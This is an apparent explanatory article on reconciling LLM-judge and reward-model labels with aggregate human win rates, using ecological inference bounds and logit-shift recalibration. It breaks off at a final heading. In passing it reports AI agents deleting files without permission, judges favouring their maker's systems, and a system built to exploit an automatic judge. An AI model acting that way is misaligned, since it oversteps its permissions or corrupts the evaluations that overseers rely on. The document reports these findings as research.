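# Correcting individual reward labels with aggregate quality signals

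## How individual rewards and win rates are measured

Developers tune large language models on human preferences. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any response. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Increasingly, the choices come from a judge, a language model asked to compare or rate responses, because judges are cheaper and faster than people.

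Reward models and judges score single responses, but the most trustworthy evidence about what people prefer is often an aggregate, which is one number for a whole group of responses. For example, people might prefer one system (a model or a particular version of one) to another in 60% of comparisons. When an aggregate conflicts with a judge's labels, using it to correct them is sometimes sound, but sometimes it commits the ecological fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a relation found between groups also holds between individuals.

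### Reward models and judges

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y). Nobody supplies the right number during training, since the data hold only choices between pairs. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that the first is preferred. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The difference in scores is therefore the log-odds of the preference. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) state the standard training loss as the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the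 chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points lower.

The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no probability, so a single score has no meaning by itself. The formula also assumes that raters' preferences are consistent with one another in a specific way, which may not be true of real raters. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give an example in *Preference learning made easy*. If raters prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 0.6, and response 2 to response 3 with probability 0.7, then under the formula they must prefer response 1 to response 3 with probability 0.778.

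Statisticians first used the formula to rank competitors, and Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) still uses it this way. On this public website, visitors put a prompt to two anonymous systems and vote for the better answer. Arena had counted more than 82 million votes by June 2026 (Arena, 2026). *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this use with reward modeling. In the Arena data it describes, 130 systems met in 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 for each system. A single response in a reward model's training data is typically compared with only one other response, once. That is too little data to score the response on its own, so the reward model has to estimate its score from other responses with similar features. If the one vote was a mistake, there are no other votes on the same response to outweigh it.

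A judge needs only a prompt, with no training on votes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, showed each judge a request and two responses, asked which response served the request better, and required a verdict of A, B or tie. They asked twice, with the order of the responses reversed, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Between 11% and 22% of comparisons came out differently in the two orders, depending on the judge. Judges can also rate one response at a time. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tried a score from 0 to 100, a five-step verbal scale, a yes-or-no question and a comparison with a fixed rival. The choice of method affected the rankings nearly as much as the choice of model did.

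The two kinds of scorer can substitute for each other. A developer can train a reward model on a judge's verdicts instead of human votes. Arena trains a reward model on its visitors' votes and uses the model's outputs as votes on new systems before enough people have voted.

### What a win rate averages

Draw a prompt, let systems A and B each write a response, and ask a rater which is better. A's win rate against B is the share of such comparisons that A wins in the long run:

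W(A, B) = average of ℓ over prompts x, responses y_A and y_B, and raters

Here ℓ is 1 if the rater prefers A's response and 0 if the rater prefers B's; Arena counts a tie as one half. Zhang and Ranganath give essentially this definition, but use the probability that raters prefer one response in each pair instead of individual raters' labels. They also prove that a measure of a system's quality must be a win rate, apart from a possible increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, if it meets two conditions. When there is only one prompt and one response on each side, it must rise with the probability that raters prefer the system's response. Otherwise, it must weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. Because of this weighting, a different mix of prompts can change the win rate even if neither system changes, so a 60% win rate is specific to the prompts and raters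 used to measure it.

The same figure can mean quite different things depending on whether it is an average over raters or over responses. Suppose ten people compare two answers to a question, and seven prefer answer A. The 70% describes that pair of answers, so it is still an individual label, though a better one than a single vote. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses data of this kind, with three human annotations for each of 1,994 items. The annotators agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

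Now suppose that ten people each compare A and B on a different question, and again seven prefer A's answer. The 70% describes A's answers as a group, so you can't tell from it alone which three lost. Most public win rates are like this, calculated from thousands of pairs of responses with one vote on each pair.

### Why the average is often the better evidence

Single votes are poor measurements. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) puts the noise in many preference datasets above 20%, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces variation in judgments to fatigue, expertise, instructions and interface design. Some of the variation is not error, because raters may read an ambiguous prompt differently or hold different values, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) stresses. The standard procedure still fits one reward model to their pooled votes. Much of the variation, whatever its source,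 averages out in a large sample. A win rate of 60% from 1,000 independent votes has a margin of error of about three percentage points, even if many of the votes were nearly random.

Han and Kim found that a judge can agree poorly with individual human votes and still rank systems almost as the voters do. Five judges re-judged 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine systems, each with one human vote attached. Agreement on single comparisons was low for all five, with a median kappa of 0.22. Yet the judge with the highest agreement, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (kappa 0.30), reversed the voters' order for only two of the 36 possible pairs of systems. GPT-6 Luna (kappa 0.05) reversed fifteen. Some of the low agreement surely comes from the voters, although with only one vote per pair it is impossible to tell whether the judge or the voter was wrong. Han and Kim cite an Arena analysis in which twelve judges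 compared 1,460 pairs of responses. Even where all twelve chose the same response, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

Averaging does not remove errors that mostly go in one direction. Gera and colleagues point out that a judge that rarely errs will still misrank a system if most of its errors favour that system. Human votes have a milder version of this problem. If people vote for the wrong system one time in five, whichever system they prefer, a true win rate of 60% is measured as 56% (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2), and collecting more votes only makes the estimate of 56% more precise.

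In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic concern that some votes express no preference at all. They argue that averaging recovers a signal when raters share an understanding of the criterion, hold stable views on it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. Clear differences in quality probably meet these conditions, but questions of harm or political neutrality often don't. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The reliability of an aggregate therefore depends on how the votes were collected, not only on how many there are.

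Sometimes experts only have time to provide enough ratings for an aggregate. Rating medical advice, for example, takes a clinician, and clinicians have little time for it. A hundred expert comparisons would estimate a win rate to within about ten percentage points, but they would provide little training data. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, describes a common compromise in health settings, in which experts write the criteria and a model applies them to each response.

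Other outcomes only become visible across many uses. In its Alignment Index, Arena (2026) compared 27 models over 90,000 real sessions of agent work and found failures such as deleting files without permission. One session can show a deletion, but it takes many sessions to show that one model deletes files more often than another. Some outcomes are never tied to a particular response. If people who get a new version of an assistant come back less often the following month, the developer has learned something important about the version but may not know which replies put them off.

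### A thousand prompts, two win rates

Suppose systems A and B each answer the same 1,000 prompts. A judge compares the answers and prefers A's on 700 prompts. People prefer A's on 600, but only their total is available, perhaps because a leaderboard published the win rate but not the individual votes. The main difficulty is deciding how to correct the judge's 1,000 labels without knowing on which prompts people disagree with it.

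Gaps of this size are common. Zhu and colleagues found that several reward models gave Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small model already tuned on preferences, much higher scores than its standing with human voters warranted, sometimes higher than those of much stronger systems. In Han and Kim's data, voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while two newer Claude models acting as judges placed it fourth. A judge can also create a gap without favouring any particular system, by exaggerating whatever lead exists. Gera and colleagues found judges that do this. Where people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, a judge built on Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Either favouritism or exaggeration could turn 600 wins for A into 700.

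One could lower the judge's scores for A until A wins 600 times, or discard the judge's verdicts and mark A's response as better on every prompt. Whether either correction helps depends on what the labels are for.

Someone who only wants a correct average win rate hardly needs individual labels. The human votes already give that average, 60%, provided they came from the right prompts and raters. A judge becomes useful when there are no votes yet, as with a new system. Its errors on individual prompts then don't affect the average as long as they cancel out.

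Correct individual labels require more than an accurate win rate. Two properties of the judge matter here, calibration and discrimination, and it can have one without the other. A judge is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 60% of the cases to which it gives a 60% chance should turn out that way. It discriminates well if it scores better examples above worse ones, whatever its average score. Suppose people prefer A's response on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and the judge gives a 0.6 probability that they prefer A on every prompt. It is perfectly calibrated on this set but can't tell A's successes from A's failures. Suppose instead that it gives 0.95 on the 600 prompts where people prefer A and 0.75 on the other 400. It now separates the two groups perfectly, but its average, 0.87, is far too high. Comparing the judge's average with the human win rate reveals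 this inflation, but it wouldn't reveal that the judge giving 0.6 everywhere had learned nothing about the responses.

Poor calibration matters little for some purposes. As Sun and colleagues argue, a developer who generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score only needs the scores to rank the responses correctly, because the same response has the highest score after any transformation that preserves the order of the scores.

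A reward model that is safe to optimise is the most demanding aim, because training pushes a system towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including kinds of response that neither A nor B produced. Evidence about A's and B's responses may therefore miss the errors that matter. Even accuracy on the right responses is not enough. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. They prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can still make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the system is likely to produce. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reaches a compatible conclusion from experiments, that high accuracy is necessary for good training results but does not guarantee them. A reward model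 that reproduces all 1,000 corrected labels in the example could therefore still be a poor target for training.

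## What a win rate leaves unknown about individual verdicts

In the example above, a judge prefers A's answer on 700 of 1,000 prompts, while people prefer it on 600. If people's preferences are the standard, the judge is wrong on between 100 and 700 prompts, and the two totals aren't enough to determine the exact number. Social scientists have worked on this problem for about a century, because governments publish census and election totals for areas but keep individual records secret.

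### Robinson's census correlations

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, a 1950 paper by the sociologist W. S. Robinson, showed how misleading area totals can be. One of its examples was the link between birthplace and literacy in the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118, on a scale from −1 to 1.

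Robinson then did what a researcher without individual records would have to do, and compared the percentage of foreign-born residents in each state with the percentage of illiterate residents. This correlation was −0.526. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy, although immigrants themselves were more often illiterate. With nine large census divisions in place of the states, the correlation was −0.619. (In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis and colleagues found that Robinson had used the wrong state data. The corrected figure for states is −0.46, so the reversal stands.)

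The sign reversed because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were unusually literate. Suppose two states are the same size. In the first, 20% of people are immigrants, and illiteracy is 8% among immigrants and 1% among natives. In the second, only 2% are immigrants, and illiteracy is 12% among immigrants and 6% among natives. Immigrants are more often illiterate in both states, yet overall illiteracy is 2.4% in the state with many immigrants and 6.1% in the state with few.

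Robinson gave the exact relation between the two kinds of correlation. Rearranged, it is:

r = η_X η_Y r_e + √(1 − η_X²) √(1 − η_Y²) r_w

Here r is the correlation among individuals, r_e is the correlation among area percentages, and r_w is the average correlation within areas. The terms η_X² and η_Y² are the shares of the variation in birthplace and in literacy that lie between areas. In the two-state example, r_e is −1, but its weight is only 0.03 because nearly all the variation is among people in the same state. The correlation within states is about 0.10 and has a weight of 0.95, so the correlation among individuals is about 0.07.

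A correlation among groups can be very strong even when the correlation among individuals is weak. It also depends on the choice of groups. For race and illiteracy, Robinson found a correlation of 0.20 among individuals, 0.77 among states and 0.95 among the nine census divisions.

Robinson concluded that researchers could not use group correlations in place of individual ones, and in 1958 the sociologist Hanan Selvin named this mistake the ecological fallacy. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) lists fields that still have this problem, including economics, where purchases are often known only by region, and public health, where agencies combine patients' records to protect privacy.

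A judge can be compared with people at the group level, by correlating their win rates across many systems, or at the individual level, by correlating their verdicts prompt by prompt. A judge can do well on the first comparison and poorly on the second.

### Bounds from the totals alone

Robinson traced the problem to the fact that the row and column totals of a two-by-two table limit the four numbers inside but don't fix them. In 1953 Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis turned these limits into a method, which Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, explain with the original example of women employed in Chicago in 1940. Of 409,853 women, 27,601 were nonwhite, and 33,674 worked in domestic service. Suppose that nobody had recorded the race of the domestic workers. The number who were white could then be anywhere from 6,073, if every nonwhite woman worked in domestic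 service, to 33,674, if none did. Between 1.6% and 8.8% of white women therefore worked in domestic service. For nonwhite women, the same totals allow any figure from 0% to 100%.

A quantity is identified if the data and stated assumptions fix its value. Here they only confine it to a range, which statisticians call partial identification. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix the value either because, as Cho and Manski point out, each additional area adds one equation and two unknowns. To get a single number, a researcher has to make a further assumption, such as that people of one group behave alike in every area. The range holds whether or not such an assumption is true.

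The same reasoning applies to a judge. Let h be the share of prompts on which people prefer A's answer, j the share on which the judge does, and a the share on which both do. Assume there are no ties. Then people alone prefer A on h − a of the prompts, the judge alone prefers A on j − a, and both prefer B on the remaining 1 − h − j + a. The judge and people agree when both prefer A or both prefer B:

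agreement = a + (1 − h − j + a) = 1 − h − j + 2a

Only a is unknown. It can't be larger than h or j, so its highest value is the smaller of the two, and agreement is then 1 − |h − j|. It also can't be so small that one of the other shares becomes negative. Its lowest value is h + j − 1, or zero if that is negative, and agreement is then |h + j − 1|. So

|h + j − 1| ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |h − j|

With h = 0.60 and j = 0.70, agreement lies between 30% and 90%. The table gives the number of prompts at both extremes and for the case where the judge's verdicts are unrelated to people's preferences.

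| | Both prefer A | Only people prefer A | Only the judge prefers A | Both prefer B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 300 | 300 | 400 | 0 | 30% |
| Unrelated verdicts | 420 | 180 | 280 | 120 | 54% |
| Highest possible | 600 | 0 | 100 | 300 | 90% |

Every row has the same two win rates, which are consistent with both a judge that is right nine times in ten and one that does worse than a coin toss. People may agree with anywhere from 300 to 600 of the judge's 700 verdicts for A, and with anywhere from none to all of its 300 verdicts for B.

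Closer win rates don't necessarily narrow the range of possible agreement. If the judge also preferred A on exactly 600 prompts, the upper bound would rise to 100%, but the lower bound would fall to 20%. The width of the range is twice the smallest of h, j, 1 − h and 1 − j, so it shrinks as either win rate approaches 0% or 100%. If people and the judge each prefer A 95% of the time, they can disagree on at most 10% of prompts, so they must agree on at least 90%. If both prefer A half the time, agreement can be anything from 0% to 100%. A win rate therefore restricts individual labels least when the systems are nearly equal in quality, as they often are when developers compare two versions of one system.

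The bounds can also be useful for a judge with a known fault. The Llama 3.1 405B judge exaggerates leads. If it gave a model a 90% win rate and people gave it 80% on the same prompts, the judge would agree with people on 70% to 90% of them. The exaggeration alone would account for only ten points of disagreement.

### Splitting the prompts

The range can narrow if totals are available for smaller groups. Suppose that 500 of the prompts ask for code and 500 are ordinary chat. People prefer A's answer on 90% of the coding prompts and 30% of the chat prompts, and the judge prefers it on 95% and 45%. The overall win rates are still 60% and 70%, but each half now has its own bounds.

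| | People prefer A | Judge prefers A | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Chat | 30% | 45% | 25% | 85% |
| All prompts, after the split | 60% | 70% | 55% | 90% |

Splitting the prompts into coding and chat raises the lowest possible agreement from 30% to 55%. In the worst case without the split, the judge preferred A mostly where people preferred B. The split rules this out because the judge and people both strongly prefer A on coding prompts and both lean towards B on chat prompts. The upper bound stays at 90% because the judge overstates A's win rate in both halves.

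A different split could lower the upper bound instead. Suppose people preferred A on 50% of coding prompts and 70% of chat prompts, while the judge preferred it on 90% and 50%. The totals would again be the same, but the judge would overstate A's win rate on coding and understate it on chat. These errors partly cancel in the overall win rate. Separating the groups lowers the highest possible agreement to 70% and leaves the lowest at 30%.

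Splitting the prompts into groups never widens the bounds, but it may not narrow them. If people prefer A 60% of the time and the judge prefers it 70% of the time on every day of the week, splitting by day leaves the bounds unchanged. Splitting is useful when the win rates differ a lot between groups. If each group holds a single prompt, every win rate is 0% or 100% and the bounds become exact, but finding those win rates requires collecting the individual labels that were missing.

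Finer groups also need more votes if the human win rates are estimates from a sample. A win rate near 50% from 50 votes has a margin of error of about 14 points, so bounds calculated from it are uncertain too. The example avoids this problem only because the human total covers the same 1,000 prompts.

Most of the remaining doubt in the example concerns chat. The judge is right on between 425 and 475 of the coding prompts, but on between 125 and 425 of the chat prompts. Someone who could collect a few individual labels would therefore learn more from chat prompts, and a later section covers how to use such labels. Additional assumptions can also narrow the range. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (2018) tested a method based on regression across groups on 459 datasets from public health, political science and sociology. Where the data met the method's conditions, it cut the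 width of the Duncan–Davis range by about 45% on average, and the narrower range still contained the true value more than 97% of the time.

### How judges compare with individual votes

Finding where real judges fall within such ranges requires human votes on the same pairs of responses the judges saw. Han and Kim had these votes for 4,000 Arena comparisons, so they could measure agreement on single verdicts and on rankings with the same data. As they expected, judges often disagreed with voters on single comparisons. They also expected judges to produce nearly the same ranking of systems as the voters, but only some did.

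For single verdicts they used Cohen's kappa, which is calculated as:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the running example, chance agreement is 54%, the figure for unrelated verdicts in the first table. Agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.78, and agreement of 30% gives −0.52.

They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a judge that reverses six pairs scores (30 − 6) / 36, or 0.67.

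| Judge | Kappa with single votes | Tau with voters' ranking | Ties | Correct conclusions on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 15% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 18% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 13% | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 12% | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 22% | 7 of 14 |

The last column covers the 23 pairs of systems for which the votes showed a statistically significant winner. Among the pairs where the judge's own verdicts were also significant, it counts how often the judge picked the same winner. The median tau was 0.67 (range 0.17 to 0.89), below the 0.8 threshold Han and Kim had set for calling rankings stable. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor result.

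If a judge with the median kappa of 0.22 labelled the 1,000 prompts in the running example, it would agree with people on about 640. About 230 of its errors would favour A and about 130 would favour B. These estimates use a kappa from other prompts and systems, so they are only a rough guide to how a typical judge might do.

These kappas probably understate how good the judges are, because single votes are noisy. If 70% of people would choose the better response in each pair, a judge that always chose it would match only 70% of the votes, for a kappa of about 0.40. Ties lower the kappas further, because Han and Kim kept only votes with a winner, so a judge's tie could never match the vote. Assuming that voters chose the left and right responses equally often, Flash-Lite matched about 60% of all votes, but about 70% of those where it named a winner.

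The judges often disagreed with the same votes. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all named a winner on 2,351 comparisons. All three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of these, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. Either the judges share a bias, or the voter made an unusual choice that three competent judges all rejected. Telling these explanations apart would require several votes on the same pair.

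*Judge's Verdict* used an easier task, comparing an answer with a known correct one. Several judges reached kappas of about 0.81, slightly above the agreement between annotators. Kappa therefore depends on the task as well as the judge, and low values are more likely where people have no reference answer and may reasonably want different things.

JuStRank, a study by Gera and colleagues, is larger but measures only rankings. It collected the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts and scored them with 48 judges, which were eight reward models and ten language models that each judged in four ways. The ten best judges' rankings had taus of 0.78 to 0.83 with Arena's, and a reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. The Arena votes were on other prompts, so the study has no kappa for single responses. However, the judges that did better on RewardBench, a benchmark of choices between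 two responses, were not always better at ranking systems.

The 0.83 is the best result out of 48 judges, while the 0.67 is the median of five, two of which scored 0.89, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Rank correlation also depends on which systems are compared. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, point out that a high correlation is easier to reach with many systems of very different quality, since even a poor judge can tell the strongest from the weakest. In their experiments with search engines, judges had trouble detecting small but statistically significant differences. A high tau over 63 systems is therefore weak support for using a judge to choose between two good ones.

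### When errors cancel

A judge can rank systems well despite many wrong verdicts because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the win rate. In the running example, the judge's win rate for A is ten points too high because the judge wrongly prefers A on 100 more prompts than it wrongly prefers B. It could wrongly prefer A on 100 prompts and B on none, or A on 400 and B on 300. The win rate is the same in both cases, but the judge gets 100 labels wrong in the first and 700 in the second.

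A ranking can be correct even if the judge's errors don't cancel completely. Random mistakes by a judge shrink a lead, as mistaken votes do, but they don't reverse it. If the judge were wrong at random on 36% of prompts, A's 60% win rate would shrink to 52.8%, and about 1,200 prompts would still be enough to detect A's lead.

Random error of this kind doesn't fit Han and Kim's best judges, however. A judge that copied the votes and added random mistakes would need more verdicts than human votes to find the better system, but Haiku and Flash-Lite needed fewer. With 25 verdicts per pair of systems, they reliably found the voters' favourite in 22 of the 23 clear pairs, while 25 human votes did so in only 15. Their verdicts followed the difference between systems more consistently than single votes did, perhaps because they were better at recognising good answers. Gera and colleagues suggest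 that judges that exaggerate leads may instead be picking up on features typical of strong systems. Such a judge could rank systems very well without being able to tell a strong system's good answers from its bad ones.

A judge's errors cancel only if it makes them at the same rates whichever system wrote the response. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) finds that this condition is enough to determine a ranking when responses have only two levels of quality. If a judge accepts 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, a system whose answers are good half the time gets a 55% acceptance rate, one whose answers are good 60% of the time gets 60%, and in general a system with a larger share of good answers ranks higher.

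With three or more levels, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose answers deserve 0, 1 or 2 points, and a lenient judge gives every 1-point answer 2 points but scores the others correctly. One system always writes 1-point answers. Another writes 2-point answers on 60% of prompts and 0-point answers on the rest, for a true average of 1.2. The judge gives the first system an average of 2 and the second 1.2, which reverses their order, even though it scores both systems by the same rule.

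Real judges do treat systems differently. In Gera and colleagues' data, most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many placed it first, while GPT-4-0613 fell from 27th in the human ranking to a median of 38th. Judges whose biases varied more from system to system tended to rank less accurately (a correlation of −0.56 with tau). Balog and colleagues found that judges favoured search systems that themselves used a language model to order the results. They also describe a search competition where a system built to exploit the automatic judge came fifth under that judge and 28th under human assessment. Adding more prompts doesn't remove these errors. For GPT-6 Luna, Han and Kim found that even 100 verdicts per pair failed to recover the voters' favourite reliably in 16 of the 23 clear pairs.

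A judge can rank systems well and still be biased. Flash-Lite scored systems from Google, its own maker, 15.5 percentage points higher than the voters did, and OpenAI's systems 12.5 points higher. It scored systems from Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did. But the voters had placed the Google and OpenAI systems in the top four positions, so these biases mostly widened the gaps between systems and did little to change their order. If Google's systems had been weaker relative to the others, the same bias might have distorted the ranking much more.

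### Whose preferences the average describes

So far, people's preferences have served as a single standard. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) tested how well one ranking describes the individual votes behind it. They used the same public release of Arena votes as Han and Kim, but a much larger share of it: about 89,000 votes that picked a winner, across 52 systems and 116 languages. A single Bradley–Terry ranking fitted to all these votes gave the actual winner a probability of at least 70% in only about one vote in ten.

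They attribute much of this to differences between language groups. Rankings fitted separately to each language or language family gave much higher probabilities than the global ranking to the responses that group's voters chose, while rankings fitted to each type of task did little better than the global one. Grok-4, one of the top five systems overall, came 52nd and last among voters writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. If a judge doesn't reproduce such differences, its errors won't be visible in a global win rate, and it would be useful to split the prompts by language when calculating bounds.

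The evidence that language matters is suggestive, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Moondra and colleagues tested each ranking on the votes they had used to fit it, and some groups had as few as 50 votes for up to 52 systems. A ranking fitted to so few votes can match chance patterns in them and look more accurate than it is. The language groups produced more sharply separated scores than random groups of votes, which counts against this explanation if the random groups were equally small. Han and Kim found little difference in judges' agreement with voters between English and the other languages combined (Flash-Lite's kappa was 0.29 and 0.33, respectively), but pooling the other languages could hide differences among them.

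Moondra and colleagues also report that five rankings together "cover" over 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. A vote counts as covered if at least one of the five gives the winner a high enough probability. This test is lenient because the ranking can be chosen after the vote is known. Two exactly opposite rankings would cover every vote between systems with a large enough gap in scores, without predicting which system would win.

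They also report the share of votes that cancel out, meaning that another voter made the opposite choice between the same two systems. They give it as nearly two-thirds in one place and 72% in another. Either figure could arise without any difference between language groups. If every group preferred A to B 60% of the time, 80% of the votes would cancel, because out of every 100 votes, the 40 for B would offset 40 of the 60 for A.

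The figure is more useful for interpreting kappa. If 72% of votes cancel, then 36% went to the less popular system in the pair and 64% to the more popular one. Someone who always named the system that voters preferred overall, without reading the responses, would have matched 64% of the votes. If voters chose left and right equally often, that is a kappa of about 0.28, higher than four of Han and Kim's five judges achieved. The comparison is a little unfair to the judges, which lost agreement through ties and were tested on only nine of the systems. Even so, a judge could reach a kappa in this range just by recognising the stronger system, without being able to tell on which prompts that system gave the worse answer.

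## Adjusting individual scores to match a known total

The judge in the running example prefers A's answer more often than people do. A mild correction is to lower its probabilities for A on every prompt until their average matches the human win rate. Election analysts routinely make a similar correction. Before an election, they estimate each registered voter's chance of supporting a party. Afterwards they learn the party's total in each precinct, but not how any one person voted, because the ballot is secret. The estimates almost never add up to the total.

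### One constant for every prompt

The analysts' usual remedy is the logit shift, which adds the same constant to the log-odds of every estimate. Rosenman and Olivella (2021), in *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates*, write it with a number a that divides the odds. A probability p becomes

p′ = p / (p + a(1 − p))

Setting a to 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and raising a lowers every one of them. Their sum therefore falls as a rises, so only one value of a gives the known total. A computer can find that value quickly by trial and error. The method works with probabilities from any source, including a judge.

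Suppose a judge gives A chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4 of winning on four prompts. These add up to 2.6, but people preferred A on only two of the four. Setting a to about 2.09 brings the sum down to 2 and changes the chances to 0.81, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.24. The third is now below one half, so the judge's verdict on that prompt changes from A to B. The other verdicts and the order of the four prompts stay the same. The 0.9 falls by 0.09 and the others by 0.16 to 0.18, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when it is close to 0 or 1.

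### Two justifications

Rosenman and Olivella give two reasons for using a single constant. One is that it changes the original probabilities as little as possible, if Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, defines the size of the change. The task is to minimise

Σ [p′ log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log((1 − p′)/(1 − p))]

while the p′ add up to the known total. Raising one p′ slightly changes this sum at a rate of log(p′/(1 − p′)) − log(p/(1 − p)), which is the change in that prompt's log-odds. At the minimum this rate must be the same for every prompt. Otherwise, raising one probability and lowering another by the same amount would keep the total and reduce the divergence. The log-odds must therefore all change by the same constant. In the four-prompt example the divergence is 0.223. Subtracting 0.15 from every probability would also bring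 the total to 2, but with a divergence of 0.238.

The other justification for the logit shift is that it approximates a conditional probability. If the four prompts are independent and the judge's probabilities are correct, we can calculate how likely A is to have won each prompt, given that it won exactly two. Weighting each of the six possible pairs of wins by its probability gives exact answers of 0.87, 0.56, 0.39 and 0.18. The logit shift comes within 0.06 of all four.

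With a thousand prompts, the exact calculation is slow, but the approximation is much more accurate than with four. Rosenman, McCartan and Olivella (2023) prove in *Recalibration of Predicted Probabilities Using the “Logit Shift”* that for large samples the error is of order 1/Σp(1 − p), so doubling the number of prompts roughly halves it. With 250 copies of each of the four prompts and a total of 500 wins, the largest error would be about 0.0002. In their simulations with 1,000 voters, they drew the original probabilities from six differently shaped distributions and set the total 20% above or below the expected one. The root-mean-square error was between 0.00015 and 0.00048. They also tried 100 voters and found that the approximation still nearly matched the exact calculation.

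The simulations show that the shift approximates the exact calculation well, but the exact calculation may not be appropriate. It assumes the original probabilities are correct and attributes the gap between the expected and actual totals to chance. If a judge's probabilities for 1,000 prompts add up to 700, chance alone would give the total a standard deviation of at most 14.5. A human total of 600 is almost seven standard deviations away, so the judge's probabilities must be wrong, or its errors must be strongly correlated across prompts. The exact calculation is therefore hardest to justify when the correction is large.

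Small gaps cause a different problem because they can arise by chance. If each of 1,000 prompts really has a 60% chance of going to A, A could easily win 615 instead of 600. As Rosenman and colleagues point out, shifting the probabilities to match that total would move them away from their true values. The shifted probabilities would be better guesses about those 1,000 votes, given the total, but worse estimates of what other people would prefer, which is what a reward model is meant to predict.

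### When the shift is exact

The shift is exact under label shift, the assumption that two populations may differ in how common each class is, but the members of each class look the same in both. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to medical diagnosis in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. A disease might be more common at one hospital than at another, while patients who have it show the same symptoms at both.

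Bayes' rule then shows how to adjust a model from the first hospital for use at the second. If Y is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the rest, the odds that a patient with symptoms x has it are

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)] × [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)]

Under label shift, the last factor is the same at both hospitals. Only the first changes, and it doesn't depend on x, so everyone's odds change by the same factor. For a judge, the two classes are wins for A and wins for B. Suppose the judge is calibrated on a set of comparisons in which A won 70%, and A wins 60% of a new set. The overall odds fall from 2.33 to 1.5, so all the judge's odds should be multiplied by 0.64. A probability of 0.9 becomes 0.85, and one of 0.5 becomes 0.39.

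The label shift assumption is harder to defend for preferences than for diseases, because a disease causes its symptoms, whereas people's preferences depend on the responses they read. A new set of prompts with more chat and less code changes the responses and therefore the win rate, but people may still judge any given pair of responses as they did before. In that case, called covariate shift, a judge that was right about each pair remains right, and its average score moves to the new win rate without adjustment. Tasche (2025) notes in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that covariate shift requires no change to the classifier in principle.

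In the running example, the judge and people compare the same answers to the same 1,000 prompts, so there is only one population. The shift can still be exact, but only if the judge overrates A by the same amount in log-odds on every prompt. A constant bias towards A's formatting might come close to this. A judge that exaggerates people's preferences needs a different correction that moves all its log-odds closer to zero.

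### Other probabilities with the same total

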